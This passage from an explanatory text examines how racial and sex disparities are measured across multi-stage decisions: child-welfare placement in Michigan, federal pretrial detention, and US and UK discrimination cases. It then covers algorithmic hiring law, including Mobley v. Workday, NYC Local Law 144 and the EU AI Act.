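With subset ignorability, a researcher would need a record of everything the investigator noticed in the home that might differ by race. Baron and colleagues don't need one, but they make two other assumptions:

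- **Assignment is as good as random** among calls in the same shift, and among investigations in the same area and year. They left out sexual abuse cases and repeat reports, which offices assign differently. In the remaining cases, the recorded features did not predict how strict the assigned screener or investigator was.
- **The person assigned affects a child's later risk only through foster care.** This is less certain for investigators, who may spend weeks in contact with a family and can refer parents to services.

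Without the second assumption, risk can include any effect of the investigation, and the investigators' overall disparity is still between 0.9 and 1.5 points, compared with 1.7 in the main analysis. The disparity would disappear only if contact with investigators lowered Black children's risk by about 5 points and raised white children's risk by about as much, which seems unlikely.

Randomly assigning investigators to families supports a credible estimate, but of something other than the effect of perceived race. The assignment doesn't vary which race an investigator perceives, so it can't show how the same investigator would have treated the same child if they had perceived a different race.

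### Dividing the disparity between the two phases

| Gap, Black minus white (percentage points) | All children | At risk | Not at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to an investigator | 5.0 | 3.8 | 5.2 |
| Placed, of those investigated | 1.7 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Placed, of all calls | 1.1 | 4.0 | 0.5 |

Baron and colleagues describe the 1.1 points as a 55% higher chance of placement for Black children with the same potential for maltreatment. The 55% is relative to the 2.0% placement rate for all calls.

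As with police stops and force, the placement rate is the product of the rates at the two stages. Among at-risk children, screeners sent 63.3% of Black children and 59.5% of white children to an investigator. With the investigators' rates from above, the gap is

0.633 × 13.4 − 0.595 × 7.6 = 8.5 − 4.5 = 4.0 percentage points

The difference in screening contributes (0.633 − 0.595) × 7.6, or 0.3 points, and the difference between investigators' placement rates contributes 0.633 × (13.4 − 7.6), or 3.7 points. As with direct and systemic discrimination in hiring, the split depends on the order of the calculation. Multiplying the screening difference by the 13.4% placement rate for Black children instead attributes 0.5 points to screening and leaves 3.5 for investigators' placement rates. Across all children, screeners account for 12.5% of the disparity by one method and 18.6% by the other.

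The screeners' share is small mainly because few investigations lead to foster care. But an investigation can itself be stressful for a family, and screeners decide who goes through one. Among children not at risk, Black children are 5.2 percentage points more likely to face an investigation. A measure that includes only foster care gives these extra investigations almost no weight.

The analysis starts with the call, so it leaves out any discrimination in whom people report. Baron and colleagues explain that they want to measure the part of the disparity that the agency can address, and most callers don't work for the agency.

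### Which children are harmed?

Investigators place at-risk children in foster care much more often than other children, so they seem able to judge risk to some extent. They also place at-risk Black children nearly twice as often as at-risk white children. Baron and colleagues argue that the lower rate may harm the white children. Earlier research in Michigan by Gross and Baron studied children whom some investigators would place and others would not. It found that those placed in foster care suffered less later maltreatment, did better at school and had less contact with the criminal justice system. If foster care has these benefits, lowering the Black placement rate to the white rate could leave more Black children in danger. Baron and colleagues roughly estimate that this change would widen the gap in adult convictions between Black and white people by 10%.

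One possible cause of the disparity is that investigators give families of their own race the benefit of the doubt. White investigators, 86% of the total, placed at-risk Black children 8.4 percentage points more often than at-risk white children, while Black investigators placed them 5.7 points less often. However, the 14.1-point difference between the two groups of investigators shrinks to 8.4 points after adjusting for their gender, caseload and other characteristics, and is no longer statistically significant.

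Baron and colleagues say that the disparity is concentrated among at-risk children. That is true of the rate per child, but less so of the number of placements. Of every 1,000 calls, about 137 involve an at-risk child. A gap of 4.0 percentage points in their placement rates means five or six extra placements, while a gap of 0.5 points among the other 863 children means about four. If these estimates are right, more than 40% of the extra placements are of Black children who would not have faced another investigation at home. Baron and colleagues agree that unnecessary placements are clearly harmful. The 0.5-point estimate is not statistically significant, so the true gap could be zero, but it could also be about twice as large as estimated.

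The measure of risk is another weakness. A child counts as at risk only if someone makes another report and a screener sends it to an investigator. If people report Black families more readily, or screeners pass on those reports more readily, some Black children will count as at risk when they are not. Baron and colleagues point out that over-reporting would make their estimate of the investigators' disparity too low. But over-reporting would also weaken the argument that foster care protected these children. Baron and colleagues find a similar overall disparity among investigators when they use more serious outcomes, such as an investigation that confirms maltreatment, which is somewhat reassuring.

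Less detailed national data show a similar pattern in most states. The average gap in investigators' decisions is 3.7 points among at-risk children and 0.6 points among the others. But the evidence that foster care helps the children involved comes from Michigan, and foster care may have different effects elsewhere.

### When the agency records another race

These estimates use race as it appears in the agency's records, which investigators can change during a case. Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2024), in *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions*, matched the records to school enrolment forms, on which parents report their child's race. For 8–9% of Black and white children, investigators had recorded a different race, usually multiracial or "other". The earlier analysis had left out those categories, which is a form of post-treatment selection because investigators can choose the category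 after they meet the family.

When race is measured by what parents reported, the investigators' disparity among at-risk children is 8.3 percentage points. Baron and colleagues attribute 2.0 of these points, or 24%, to children whose recorded race differs from the race their parents reported.

That share looks too large. These children are only about a tenth of at-risk Black children, so the gap among them would have to be about 20 points to add 2.0 points to the total. But in the February 2024 draft, investigators placed 3.2% of the Black children whose race they had recorded differently. Even if all the placed children were at risk, the placement rate among at-risk children in this category would be only about 19%. Leaving these children out probably hides some disparity, but the 24% is not a reliable estimate of how much.

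The record of race an auditor should use depends on the question. Disparate treatment depends on the race the investigator perceived, which may not match the final record or the parents' report. The parents' report is better for studying how the agency treats families who consider themselves Black.

### Correcting for earlier screening with an algorithm

The companion paper also considers replacing investigators' decisions with an algorithm. Baron and colleagues trained separate models for Black and white children to predict whether a child would be investigated again, then simulated placing every child whose predicted risk exceeded a threshold. Keeping each group's overall placement rate unchanged required thresholds of 29.9% for white children and 24.2% for Black children. Among at-risk children who reached the investigation stage, the gap in placement rates between Black and white children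 was about 4 percentage points under the algorithm, compared with 5.8 under human investigators.

| Threshold for white children | Result for at-risk children |
|---|---|
| 29.9% | Same overall placement rates as now, gap of about 4 points among those investigated |
| 28.6% | No gap among those investigated |
| 28.0% | No gap among all calls |

At 28.6%, an audit that starts with the investigation would find no disparity. But a smaller share of at-risk white children reaches that stage, so at-risk Black children would still go into foster care more often overall. To close the remaining gap, the algorithm has to place 7.5% of investigated at-risk white children and 7.0% of investigated at-risk Black children:

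0.595 × 7.5 ≈ 0.633 × 7.0 ≈ 4.4%

The policy that removes the total disparity therefore creates a small disparity in the other direction at the investigation stage. An auditor who looks only at that stage might report this disparity as a fault.

All three policies also treat children differently because of race. With a threshold of 28.0% for white children and 24.2% for Black children, a child with a predicted risk of 26% goes into foster care if Black and stays at home if white. A flip test would show a direct effect of race, just as it would show one of sex in the liver transplant formula. Lowering the threshold also can't help the at-risk white children whom screeners turned away. It makes up for them in the average by placing other white children in foster care, including some who would have been safe at home.

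### Three decisions about pretrial detention

Grossman, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Racial bias as a multi-stage, multi-actor problem*, studied the longer process by which a federal court decides whether to detain defendants before trial. Working with one district court, they analysed 4,809 cases from October 2009 to October 2019. All the defendants were US citizens; 40% were white, 35% Black and 25% Hispanic.

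Within 48 hours of an arrest, the court holds an initial hearing, where a prosecutor can ask for detention. For some charges, including many drug and violent offences, the law entitles the prosecutor to a detention hearing, and the judge has to detain the defendant until that hearing. The court detained 98% of defendants when prosecutors asked for detention and released 92% when they did not.

Next, a pretrial services officer investigates the defendant's background and recommends release or detention. At the detention hearing, usually held within three business days of the initial hearing, a judge considers this recommendation and arguments from both sides. Defendants can also consent to detention, which ends the process for now.

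Grossman and colleagues compared defendants in two ways. The risk-adjusted comparison holds fixed only a score, based mainly on criminal history, that predicts whether a defendant will miss court, be rearrested or have their release revoked. The conventional analysis of disparate treatment holds fixed everything on record, including the exact charges and the judge. The table shows how many percentage points less likely each group was to get a favourable decision than white defendants. An asterisk marks a gap that is not statistically significant.

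| | Hispanic, same risk score | Hispanic, same full record | Black, same risk score | Black, same full record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release at the initial hearing | 13.2 | 3.5 | 2.7* | −0.8* |
| Recommendation for release | 0.8* | 3.5* | 5.4 | 1.6* |
| Release after the investigation | 0.9* | 2.9* | 2.3* | −0.7* |
| Release at any point | 5.9 | 3.8 | 1.6* | −1.4* |

The largest gap is for Hispanic defendants at the initial hearing. It is close to the gap in prosecutors' requests, which sought detention 12 percentage points more often for Hispanic defendants than for white defendants with the same score. The gap at the hearing falls to 9.6 points if the model allows a curved relationship between risk and release, but remains significant.

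For Black defendants, the clearest gap is in the officers' recommendations. Most of it disappears after adjustment for past violations of probation or parole, which were 12 points more common among Black defendants than among white defendants with the same score. Grossman and colleagues suggest that closer supervision of Black people may lead to more recorded violations. They found no significant gap in releases after the investigation, and suggest that judges may correct for the disparity in recommendations. That is possible, but the estimated gaps of 5.4 points in recommendations and 2.3 points in releases each have a standard error of 2.4, so they may not differ.

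The later stages have the same selection problem as police stop records. If prosecutors seek detention for Hispanic defendants on weaker grounds, it could still be unfair to release those who remain in custody at the same rate as white defendants with the same scores.

### Days in jail before release

An end-to-end measure of release counts a defendant who goes home after the initial hearing the same as one who goes home after several days in jail. For Hispanic defendants, the risk-adjusted gap is 13.2 points at the initial hearing but 5.9 points for release at any point. The smaller number is correct, but it leaves out the time defendants spent in jail before their release.

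In the raw data, the court eventually released 73% of white defendants, 52% of Hispanic defendants and 48% of Black defendants. Among those released, about 27% of white defendants had to wait until after the initial hearing, compared with 56% of Hispanic and 48% of Black defendants.

Grossman and colleagues argue that this would matter even without a gap in final outcomes, because jail does the most harm at the beginning. They recommend measuring disparities both at each stage and over the whole process. Stage-by-stage estimates also show where a change might help. Many other federal courts already complete the pretrial services investigation before the initial hearing, so prosecutors and judges learn about risk earlier.

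Another option is to release low-risk defendants by default. Grossman and colleagues estimate that releasing everyone with a criminal history score of 4 or less would have freed about 750 more people and led to about 100 more violations (missed court dates, rearrests or revoked releases). If the newly released defendants' odds of a violation were ten times higher than estimated, the increase would be about 350 violations rather than 100.

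### Why the full record gives a smaller gap

At the initial hearing, the gap between Hispanic and white defendants is 13.2 points with only the risk score held fixed and 3.5 points with the full record held fixed. Much of the difference comes from the charges. Hispanic defendants were 15 points more likely than white defendants with the same risk score to face a charge that entitled the prosecutor to a detention hearing. Such a charge raised the chance that the prosecutor would ask for detention by about 36 points. The difference in these charges therefore accounts for about 5 points (0.15 × 36) of the 12-point gap in prosecutors' requests.

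Holding the charge fixed removes those 5 points. This is correct for testing whether prosecutors responded to a defendant's perceived ethnicity at the hearing, but it is a mistake for testing whether risk justifies the whole gap, because the charge affects detention beyond what the risk score can explain. Grossman and colleagues call this mistake included-variable bias. They conclude that most of the gap in prosecutors' requests comes from policies and practices, including the entitlement, and not from racial animus.

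However, a prosecutor also chose the charges. If perceived ethnicity influenced that choice, some of what looks like disparate impact at the initial hearing results from earlier disparate treatment. Their analysis can't show whether this happened, because it starts after the charging decision. Rehavi and Starr found disparate treatment in federal charging, so the possibility seems worth checking.

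The two methods also differ less over the whole process. For release at any point, the gap for Hispanic defendants is 5.9 points with the risk score held fixed and 3.8 points with the full record held fixed.

### The same score or the same outcome

Grossman and colleagues compare people with the same predicted risk at the time of the decision, while Baron and colleagues compare people who would have the same outcome later. The two comparisons can give different results even if the predictions are perfectly accurate.

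Suppose a court releases everyone with a 10% chance of violating the terms of release and detains everyone with a 30% chance. Each group has 100 defendants.

| | Group w | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants with a 10% chance | 80 | 50 |
| Defendants with a 30% chance | 20 | 50 |
| Would commit a violation | 8 + 6 = 14 | 5 + 15 = 20 |
| Detained, of those who would | 6 of 14 (43%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |

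The court treats everyone with the same score alike, so there is no risk-adjusted disparity. But among people who would commit a violation, it detains members of group b at a rate 32 percentage points higher. Grossman and colleagues prefer to compare predicted risk because courts have allowed policies that rank people by risk and apply one threshold to everyone.

This objection is weaker in Michigan. In the example, group b has the higher average risk, but Baron and colleagues estimate that white children are at slightly higher risk than Black children. An accurate rule with one threshold would therefore probably place white children more often, yet investigators place them less often.

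Grossman and colleagues' approach depends more on the quality of the risk score. Prosecutors and judges may know things that the score leaves out, such as gang membership. Label bias could also make the score too high for some groups, in which case adjusting for it would hide part of the disparity. The gap for Hispanic defendants at the initial hearing ranges from 10.8 to 19.8 points across the four risk measures they tried, so its existence is much more certain than its size.

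## Earlier stages in discrimination law

Courts also have to choose a starting point. A worker who loses a job or a promotion may trace the loss to a test, a supervisor's report or a pay decision made years earlier, and a judge has to decide whether that earlier event is part of the case. In American courts, the answer depends on whether the claim is for disparate impact or disparate treatment, and on how long the worker waited to complain.

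### A fair result after an unfair test

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) concerned four Black employees of a Connecticut agency who were provisional supervisors. They had to pass a written test to keep their posts, and all four failed. They sued, arguing that the test disproportionately excluded Black candidates and wasn't related to the job. About a month before the trial, the state promoted some of those who had passed, based on their past work, their supervisors' recommendations and, to a lesser extent, seniority. It also took steps to ensure a significant number of minority supervisors.

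| | Black candidates | White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Took the test | 48 | 259 |
| Passed | 26 (54%) | 206 (80%) |
| Promoted, of those who passed | about 42% | about 17% |
| Promoted, of all who took the test | 22.9% | 13.5% |

The third row follows from the other figures. As in the hiring example where a model offsets a filter, the second stage more than offset the first. The state argued that this final result, its "bottom line", was a complete defence.

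The Court disagreed by five votes to four. Justice Brennan, writing for the majority, relied on the wording of Title VII, which protects "any individual", and reasoned that promoting other Black candidates did not help the four who had failed. In dissent, Justice Powell argued that disparate impact is a claim about groups, so the employees couldn't use group figures from the middle of the process to prove discrimination and then refuse to consider group figures from the end. He also predicted that employers would drop tests or adopt quotas.

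Powell was right that the evidence consisted of group figures. But anyone who fails a pass-fail test is out of the process, so averaging over the whole group hides a loss that is never made up to them.

*Teal* doesn't show that an auditor can prove disparate treatment the same way. The test was neutral on its face, and the employees didn't have to show that anyone responded to their race. The pass rates came from two actual groups of candidates, not from the same candidates perceived in two different ways. The state could still have defended the test by showing that it measured skills a supervisor needs. In a disparate treatment case, the final result has some relevance because a balanced workforce can be evidence about an employer's intent, but it can't excuse a specific act of discrimination.

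Since 1991, Title VII has required a plaintiff who claims disparate impact to identify the particular practice that causes it. If the parts of a decision process can't be separated for analysis, the plaintiff may treat the whole process as one practice. If an employer keeps no record of what its search filter removed, a court may therefore examine the filter, the model and the recruiter together.

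### Credentials and unequal schools

*Teal* builds on *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the 1971 case that established disparate impact under Title VII. Before Title VII, Duke Power had restricted Black employees to its labour department. From 1965, employees needed either a high school diploma or passing scores on two aptitude tests to transfer out of that department. New employees needed both to work in any other department. These requirements excluded far more Black workers than white ones, in a state where Black children had long attended inferior segregated schools. The Court struck the requirements down because the company had not shown that they were related to job performance.

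The same reasoning protects an employer whose requirement is job-related. A hospital may require a nursing licence even if discrimination in schools has made licences rarer in one group. The hospital didn't run the schools, can't fix them through its hiring, and needs nurses who can do the work. On this view, it is not liable for the schools' discrimination, and an audit of the hospital can take the licence as given.

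The objection is that such an employer still passes on the earlier harm, which Bohren and colleagues would count as systemic discrimination. American law only partly answers this objection, by letting a plaintiff win by identifying an alternative practice that the employer refuses to adopt. The employer's protection also depends on whether the credential shows that someone can do the job. A nursing licence does, but a vendor's "fit score" deserves the same treatment only if the employer can show that it predicts performance.

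### A biased report and an unbiased decision

In disparate treatment cases, courts often have to decide whose intent counts. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011) involved Vincent Staub, a technician and army reservist. His supervisor, Janice Mulally, resented his absences for training and told a colleague she wanted to get rid of him. In January 2004 she gave him a disciplinary warning, which he said was baseless. In April her boss, Michael Korenchuk, told the head of human resources, Linda Buck, that Staub had violated the warning. Buck reviewed Staub's file and fired him.

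Nobody claimed that Buck was hostile to reservists. An audit that starts at Buck's decision and holds the personnel file fixed would find that Staub's military service had no effect. Starting the audit earlier, at Mulally's warning, allows for the possibility that the file would have been different if Staub had not served, in which case he might have kept his job.

An appeals court had ruled for the hospital because Buck made some enquiries of her own and didn't rely entirely on the two supervisors. The Supreme Court reversed. It held that an employer is liable if a supervisor acts out of hostility to the protected status and intends the act to lead to dismissal or a similar penalty, and if the act is a proximate cause of that penalty, meaning one that is not too remote. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, an employer could protect itself by giving the final decision to an isolated official who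 reads only the file.

An independent investigation clears the employer only if the employer shows that the dismissal had reasons unrelated to the biased report.

But the Court didn't treat every effect of an earlier bias as grounds for liability. Staub had argued that a biased entry in his file was enough, even if the supervisors never meant it to get him fired. The Court answered that this wasn't sufficient, even if the entry made his dismissal foreseeable. It also doubted that one employee's hostile motive could be combined with another's innocent decision to make the employer liable. *Staub* therefore moves the starting point back to an earlier stage only if someone at that stage intended the harm. A measured total effect can show that the earlier stage affected the outcome, but not that anyone there intended the harm.

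Justice Alito, joined by Justice Thomas, would have looked for the motive at a later stage, in the mind of whoever makes the decision. He would treat an official who rubber-stamps a recommendation as having delegated the decision, but would not hold an employer liable if it reasonably investigated the suspicion of bias and found too little to support it.

The Court decided *Staub* under a statute that protects members of the armed forces. It described that statute as very similar to Title VII, and appeals courts have since applied *Staub*'s rule in Title VII cases. The Court did not decide whether an employer is liable when the biased person is a co-worker. In *Vasquez v. Empress Ambulance Service* (2016), the federal appeals court in New York held that an employer can be liable if it negligently acts on a co-worker's false accusations. The employer had fired a woman based on messages supplied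 by the man she had accused of harassment, and had refused to look at her phone.

### Old decisions and new paychecks

Time limits create another starting point. A worker has to file a Title VII charge within 180 or 300 days of the discriminatory act, depending on the state. If an older act still affects the worker, a court has to decide whether anything unlawful happened within the filing period.

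In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United Air Lines, Inc. v. Evans* (1977), the airline had made Carolyn Evans resign in 1968 because it didn't allow its female flight attendants to marry. She filed no charge within the 90 days then allowed. United rehired her in 1972 as a new employee, without credit for her earlier service. She argued that the seniority system carried the old discrimination forward.

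The Court accepted that the seniority system gave present effect to past discrimination, but found no present violation because United gave no credit for earlier service to anyone, man or woman, who had left and returned. The Court said the forced resignation might be useful background evidence, but was otherwise "merely an unfortunate event in history". Justice Marshall's dissent starts from the fact that Evans would have had the seniority she was asking for if she had been a man.

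In causal terms, the majority held the break in service fixed and found no direct effect of sex, while Marshall let the break vary with sex and found a total effect. Both were right about the facts, but they disagreed about whether the law still allowed a comparison that began in 1968.

The U.S. Supreme Court reached a different result in *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986). North Carolina's agricultural extension service had separate Black and white branches until 1965 and paid its Black employees less. Some of the gap remained after the branches merged and persisted after 1972, when Title VII began to cover public employers. The Court held that every paycheck that gave a Black employee less than a similarly situated white one was a new violation, even though the pattern began before Title VII applied.

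The plaintiffs relied partly on regressions, one of which estimated that in 1974 Black employees earned $331 a year less than white employees with the same job title, education and tenure. The lower courts had rejected this evidence because it left out other influences on pay, such as differences between counties. The Supreme Court replied that a missing variable normally affects how convincing a regression is, not whether a court may consider it. So a plaintiff doesn't have to prove subset ignorability before a judge will consider a regression.

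Lilly Ledbetter worked at a Goodyear plant in Alabama from 1979 to 1998. She presented evidence that supervisors had given her poor evaluations because of her sex, which held back her raises for years, and by the end she earned less than any male colleague. A jury believed her, but the only pay decisions within the 180-day filing limit were those denying her a raise in 1997 and 1998. She didn't claim before the Supreme Court that those decisions were themselves biased.

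In *Ledbetter v. Goodyear Tire & Rubber Co.* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected Lilly Ledbetter's pay discrimination claim by five votes to four. Justice Alito wrote that disparate treatment requires intent, and that she was trying to shift the intent behind the old evaluations forward to later, innocent decisions. He distinguished *Bazemore* as involving an employer that still applied a discriminatory pay structure, whereas Goodyear's system was neutral and only the supervisors' evaluations used in it were biased.

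Congress overturned the result within two years. Under the *Lilly Ledbetter Fair Pay Act of 2009*, a violation occurs each time an employer makes a payment that results "in whole or in part" from a discriminatory pay decision or other practice. A worker can recover back pay for up to two years before the charge. An audit of pay may now have to examine evaluations that a supervisor wrote long ago. The rule covers discrimination in compensation, so it doesn't reopen an old refusal to hire, and *Evans* still limits how far back a claim about most other decisions can go.

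### A neutral criterion that tracks sex

British law puts less weight on motive. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a couple who were both 61 visited a public swimming pool. The council let people of state pension age in free. That age was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so Mrs James got in free and Mr James paid 75 pence.

The council wanted to help people with reduced incomes, and its rule didn't mention sex. The House of Lords, then the highest court, still held by three votes to two that the rule was direct discrimination, the British counterpart of disparate treatment. The majority reasoned that Mr James would have got in free but for his sex, and that the council's good motive made no difference.

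An auditor could easily miss this by holding pension status fixed and changing only sex, because the price then stays the same. Pension status was itself defined by sex, so holding it fixed removes the effect the auditor is trying to measure. If the auditor holds age fixed instead, the price changes with sex.

Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth (2023), in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms*, use this line of cases to argue that some algorithms discriminate directly under UK and EU law. Lawyers had mostly treated algorithmic bias as indirect discrimination, the counterpart of disparate impact. The classification matters because an employer can justify indirect discrimination as a proportionate way to reach a legitimate aim, but usually can't justify direct discrimination.

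Amazon's experimental hiring tool is a useful test of the argument. Reuters reported in 2018 that the tool had learned from past applications to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", and that Amazon had abandoned it. Not every woman's résumé contains the word, so the match with sex is looser than in *James*, but almost everyone marked down for it is a woman. The European Court of Justice reasoned similarly in *Dekker* (1990), where it treated refusing to employ someone because of pregnancy as direct sex discrimination, although most women applying for a job aren't pregnant.

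The argument is much weaker for a feature such as a postcode or a gap in employment, which affects many people in both groups. Courts would probably treat the use of such a feature as indirect discrimination, even if a developer could have predicted which group would lose more. A difficult case lies in between, where a model combines dozens of weak signals, none of which tracks sex on its own, into something close to a record of each applicant's sex.

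### Training data and customer ratings

None of the American cases above involved a trained model, so applying them to one requires some inference. The inference is easiest when a supervisor's rating is an input to the software. Suppose a supervisor gives a worker a low rating out of racial hostility, hoping to block a promotion, and a program then ranks staff by rating. Like Buck, the program has no hostile motive, but under *Staub*'s reasoning the employer should still be liable for the result.

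If the manager was biased but didn't intend any consequence for the worker's career, *Staub* gives the worker much weaker support for a claim. An audit that began with the rating would find the same total effect with or without that intent, so the employer couldn't use it to distinguish the two cases.

The rule is harder to apply to biased training data. The managers who gave past workers low ratings may have acted out of hostility, but they did not know of the applicants whom a model trained on those ratings now rejects. The company that deploys the model may know that the model will reject these applicants without being hostile to them. In that case, the motive and the harmful decision belong to different people, a combination the Court was reluctant to accept.

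There are still good arguments for holding the deployer responsible. Its own managers may have produced the ratings, and it chose to train the model on them. A model that sees only the file is in the same position as the isolated official that worried the Court in *Staub*. If using such a model could break the link between a biased supervisor and the decision, an employer could avoid liability by automating the last step.

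A deployer might also learn from an audit that its data are biased and continue anyway. *Staub* notes that tort law treats a person as intending a result that they believe is substantially certain. But intending a rejection is different from intending it because of race. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case, the Supreme Court held that a discriminatory purpose requires acting because of the harm to a group, not merely in spite of it. Defendants would rely on that distinction, which seems a serious obstacle to a disparate treatment claim based on knowledge alone.

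How the model uses the data may matter more than how the data arose. If a model gives the same résumé a lower score under a name that suggests group b, it now applies a different rule to each group. That resembles the pay structure in *Bazemore*, and a plaintiff may not need to prove anything about the managers who supplied the training data. A model that receives no group signal and ranks people by biased ratings looks more like the systems in *Evans* and *Ledbetter*, where a neutral rule processed biased inputs. A flip test can distinguish these cases, but a plaintiff in an American court would still have to connect a difference in scores to someone's intent.

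Bias in customer ratings is further removed from the employer. Suppose a delivery company drops couriers whose average rating is below 4.6. For the same service, customers give a courier 4.7 on average when they perceive the courier as w and 4.5 when they perceive the courier as b. With the rating held fixed, changing the perception from w to b makes no difference to the company's decision. But if the perception changes from the customer's rating onward, the average falls from 4.7 to 4.5 and the courier loses the job.

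The company can argue that customers aren't its agents, that it can't read their minds, and that satisfaction is a legitimate measure of performance. *Staub* left open whether employers are liable even for co-workers, over whom they have far more control. But employers have long been unable to defend discrimination by pointing to customers' preferences. In *Diaz v. Pan American World Airways* (1971), an appeals court refused to let an airline hire only women as cabin attendants because passengers preferred them. Pan Am had openly adopted the preference as a rule about sex, though, while the delivery company uses a number that doesn't mention race.

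*Vasquez* suggests a middle position, in which the company would be liable for biased ratings if it had good reason to distrust them and failed to check. This seems sensible, since only the company can compare ratings with records of late or damaged deliveries. But *Vasquez* concerned one co-worker's accusations, and applying it to customer ratings would extend it considerably. A disparate impact claim would be simpler, because the courier wouldn't have to show what any customer or manager intended.

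### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known American test of these questions is a lawsuit against Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says that employers using it rejected him for more than 100 jobs he was qualified for. Some rejections came outside business hours or within an hour of his application.

On July 12, 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination under Title VII, the federal age discrimination law and an older civil rights statute, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, a case history that draws on the orders themselves. Accounts of the ruling disagree about whether these claims survived. Lin allowed the disparate impact claims to continue. Mobley had alleged that Workday trained its tools on biased data. Given that allegation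 and the number and timing of the rejections, Lin found it plausible that the software was screening him out for something other than his qualifications.

The training data therefore helped Mobley's disparate impact claim, while his claim of intentional discrimination failed. Workday was not his prospective employer. Lin rejected the theory that it was an employment agency but let the case proceed on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent.

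In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to go forward as a nationwide collective action, and in July she included applicants whom Workday's HiredScore features had scored, ranked or screened. Workday then argued that the age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants sue for disparate impact. Lin rejected that argument on March 6, 2026 (HR Dive, 2026). The same order dismissed some claims under California law and one plaintiff's disability claim, with permission to try again. Bussing (2026), in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, thinks that commentators made too much of this order.

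The plaintiffs amended their complaint later that month. They alleged that the tools use signs of ill health, such as medical leave and interruptions in employment. On June 22 Lin let the California claims proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools in that state, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. The disability claims survived too, as MLex reported in *US judge finds Workday must face Calif. discrimination claims over AI hiring* (2026). In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

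These rulings decide which claims may proceed, not whether the software discriminates. Workday denies that it does, and told HR Dive that its recruiting tools are not trained to use or even identify race, age or disability. If true, this is a good answer to a claim that the software responds directly to those traits, but not to a disparate impact claim, because a tool that can't identify older applicants could still reject them at a higher rate than younger ones.

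### The retreat from disparate impact

In an April 2025 executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. The EEOC told its staff to close pending disparate-impact charges by the end of September. In December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for federally funded programmes, and in a June 2026 opinion it called the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional.

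Kim and Eisler point out in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* (2026) that private plaintiffs such as Mobley can still sue and that a later administration can reverse the opinion. But a worker who can't afford a lawsuit is now unlikely to get federal help with a disparate impact claim.

The scope of disparate treatment therefore matters more now. Under *Teal*, a regulator could challenge a biased filter at the start of a pipeline without proving that anyone intended the bias. A regulator limited to disparate treatment must show that someone with a discriminatory motive shaped the filter, or that the filter sorts people by a protected trait. If courts read *Staub* narrowly, many early stages will fall outside federal enforcement even when an audit can measure their effects.

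Kim and Eisler think that disparate impact law suits algorithms better than people, and that it may be easiest to apply to software even as the Supreme Court narrows it for human decisions. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Court found that employees could not jointly challenge the discretionary decisions of thousands of managers, because those decisions were not a common practice. A screening model, by contrast, applies one set of criteria to everyone, and Lin called Workday's system a "unified policy". A plaintiff can also rerun a model with a feature removed, which makes it easier to propose a less exclusionary alternative.

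Kim and Eisler overstate how consistent the software is. Language models can assess the same résumé differently on two runs, as the tests with summaries showed, so a plaintiff needs many runs to find a pattern. A pipeline may also contain several models, and Kim and Eisler acknowledge that applicants can't see which model handles intake, parsing or scoring. They propose letting testers submit fictitious applicants, requiring employers to report outcomes by group, and giving regulators a right to aggregate results. Testers and outcome reports would help with both kinds of claim, though fictitious applicants would reveal little about bias in the training data.

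### What New York and the EU require

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers to have certain automated hiring tools independently audited within the year before use. The auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by the highest group's rate. For a tool that produces scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The employer must publish a summary, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

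This is an impact analysis of a single stage. Suppose an analyst selects 40% of applicants from group b and 50% from group w by hand, and a tool then shortlists 30% of those selected from each group. The tool's impact ratio is 1.00. Over both steps, 12% of applicants from group b and 15% from group w reach the shortlist, a ratio of 0.80. An auditor who receives only the tool's records can comply fully with the law without learning about this difference.

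The EU's AI Act starts at an earlier stage, with the data that developers use to train, validate and test high-risk systems, which include most hiring software. Under Article 10, developers must examine where the data came from, how they were labelled and cleaned, and what is missing. They must also state what the data are supposed to measure, which should reveal, for example, whether arrests are being used as a measure of offences. And they must look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where a system's outputs become its later inputs, as when a model is trained on its own shortlists.

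| | Local Law 144 | AI Act, Article 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Who examines | An independent auditor | The developer |
| What they examine | The tool's selections or scores | Training, validation and test data |
| Required measure | Ratios by sex and race | None specified |
| Origin of training data and labels | Not required | Required |
| Same person under two perceptions | Not required | Not required |

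The European duty applies to much earlier stages, but it may be harder to enforce. For hiring systems, the developer can normally assess its own compliance without an outside body. The Act also prescribes no particular test, so two developers could examine the same data by different methods and reach different conclusions. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for hiring systems and similar uses to December 2, 2027.

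Employers that use the software will have a narrower duty to ensure that the input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. An employer that filters applicants before the software scores them controls part of that input, so one can reasonably argue that it has to examine its own filter.
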